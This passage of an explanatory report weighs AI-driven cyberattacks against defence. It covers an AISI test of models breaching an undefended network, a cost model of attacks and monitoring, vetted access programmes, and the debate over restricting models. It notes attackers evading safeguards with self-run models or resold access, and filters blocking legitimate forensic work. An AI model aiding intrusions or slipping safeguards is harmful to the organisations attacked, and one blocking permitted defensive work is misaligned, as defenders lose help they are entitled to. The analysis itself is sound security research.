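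Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. Security software ran automatically, but neither people nor agents investigated its alerts or responded to the attack, so a model could act conspicuously for 15 hours without intervention. If a real security team had the same chance each hour of noticing the intrusion and took five hours on average, about 5% of 15.4-hour attacks would finish unnoticed, compared with 35% of attacks as fast as the quickest run.

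Some differences from real networks may have made the test harder for the models. Zero Energy was small and tidy, while many companies have forgotten accounts and old machines that give an intruder more ways in. AISI also expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test therefore shows that defenders can't rely on good security settings alone to keep out the strongest models, but it doesn't show how often those models would beat a defended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, like the smaller ones that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran.

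### What attempts and monitoring cost

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, an attacker pays an average of

*c* / *s*

for each success. A defender's daily cost is

*M* + *n* × *m* + *r* × *h*

Here *M* is the fixed cost of collecting logs and running detection software, *n* is the number of alerts, and *m* is the model cost of investigating one. People review *r* of the cases, at a cost of *h* each.

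Suppose an attempt on the machine-parts company costs $168, the median in AISI's test, and has a 1% chance of success. The company spends $300 a day on logs and detection. Its agents investigate 1,000 alerts at $0.50 each, and its staff review 20 cases at $30 each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Attacker's cost per success | Defender's cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $16,800 | $1,400 |
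| Models cost a tenth as much | $1,680 | $950 |
| Alerts and human reviews double | $16,800 | $2,500 |
| Four agents do each job in half the time | $33,600 | $1,900 |
| An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time | $168,000 | $1,400, plus the cost of the improvement |

**Model prices.** A tenfold fall in model prices cuts the attacker's cost by 90% but the defender's by only 32%, because the defender also pays for logs and people. Actual prices differ by more than tenfold. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a cyber-range test of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model usually succeeds less often, but at these prices DeepSeek would cost less per success than Opus even if it succeeded only one-fiftieth as often.

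Nearly all alerts are false, so the cost of investigation depends largely on the number of false alerts. Cheaper models barely reduce the cost of human review, which starts at $600 a day and rises to $1,200 if the number of alerts doubles, as it might in an alert flood. Better triage therefore saves the company more than a lower model price if it sends fewer cases to people without hiding real attacks.

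For both attackers and defenders, using four agents to finish in half the time doubles the cost, but the speed may be worth the price to an attacker. If four agents could cut the 15.4-hour attack to 7.7 hours, it would cost $336 instead of $168. Against a security team that takes five hours on average to detect an attack, the share of attacks that finish unnoticed would rise from 5% to 21%, and the cost of each unnoticed attack would fall from about $3,700 to $1,600. The team could cancel this gain by halving its detection time. It would need four agents only on the 20 serious cases, which would add $10 a day, rather than on every alert, which would add $500. These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that the work divides well and that extra attacking agents don't attract more attention.

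Comparing the attacker's total with the defender's doesn't show who is winning. An attack is profitable if the stolen property is worth more than *c* / *s*, and a defence is worth paying for if it prevents losses greater than its cost. At the starting prices, a criminal would lose money attacking companies with only $5,000 worth of data to steal, but a tenfold fall in model prices would make those attacks profitable. Murphy and Stone see this danger for neglected organisations. Such a company can protect itself by making attempts fail more often, since a tenfold fall in the success rate cancels a tenfold fall in price.

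The formula leaves out some of the attacker's costs, such as those of selling stolen data and avoiding arrest, which don't fall when models get cheaper. But some attackers make other people pay for their computing, as in the six-hour credential theft. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. A company that cleans up only part of an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper.

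Real attacks have begun to increase, though more slowly than the search for flaws. As of early November 2026, officials had seen software makers fix record numbers of flaws, but no matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access among the reasons, and notes that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

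### Who gets the strongest models

Defenders can match attackers' models only if they are allowed to use equally capable ones. Safeguards on commercial models sometimes block defenders, as when filters stopped Hugging Face's forensic work. Special access programmes are meant to solve this. The developer checks who an organisation is and what it plans to do, then gives it a stronger model than the public can use, or the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Google's early release of Carbon are examples.

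A company that applies to one of these programmes in the middle of an attack may get access too late. An intruder who takes over a vetted organisation's account may be able to use the model, so the developer still has to monitor what approved users do. Developers have good reason to start with large organisations and the maintainers of widely used software, which leaves out most small companies.

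Early access to a model helps defenders most before attackers get a similar one. In one AISI test reported by The Decoder, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, though The Decoder's headline gives the gap in cyber performance as four months. AISI cautions that an earlier narrowing of the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Even so, defenders should probably plan for a head start of months rather than years.

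Defenders can use open-weight models without anyone's approval, as Hugging Face did. But somebody has to buy or rent the machines, set up the agents and protect them from text planted by attackers. A shop with ten employees is unlikely to do any of this. It depends on its software makers to fix flaws and on a service provider to watch for intruders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while other organisations, and whole countries, fall further behind.

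### Restriction or wide access

The case for restricting these models is that a few of them have abilities that others lack. GPT-6.2 Astra always solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Releasing such a model without safeguards would give criminals that ability sooner than they would otherwise get it. Releasing it for defense doesn't remove the danger, since tools for finding flaws can help attackers too (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A developer can widen access later but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

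Supporters of wide access reply that restriction hinders law-abiding defenders more than determined attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers can avoid safeguards by running their own models, and that they don't need expert agents because repeated failures do them little harm. It proposes giving defenders agents that can attack, so that defenders find their own weaknesses first. A test by the consultancy Booz Allen also suggests that restricting one model may achieve little. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that at first only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network, but that cheap supporting software then closed the gap.

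The case for restricting access to a model is strongest when the model is new and clearly ahead of what attackers already have. Once open models or better software catch up, the restriction mainly burdens defenders. Delaying attackers is also useful only if defenders act in the meantime. Giving maintainers of widely used software early access can protect even a ten-person company, without the company having to use the model itself. But if only a third of businesses have a policy of installing updates within two weeks, many will still be exposed when attackers catch up. Automatic updates would help these businesses more than permission to use a model they have no staff to run.
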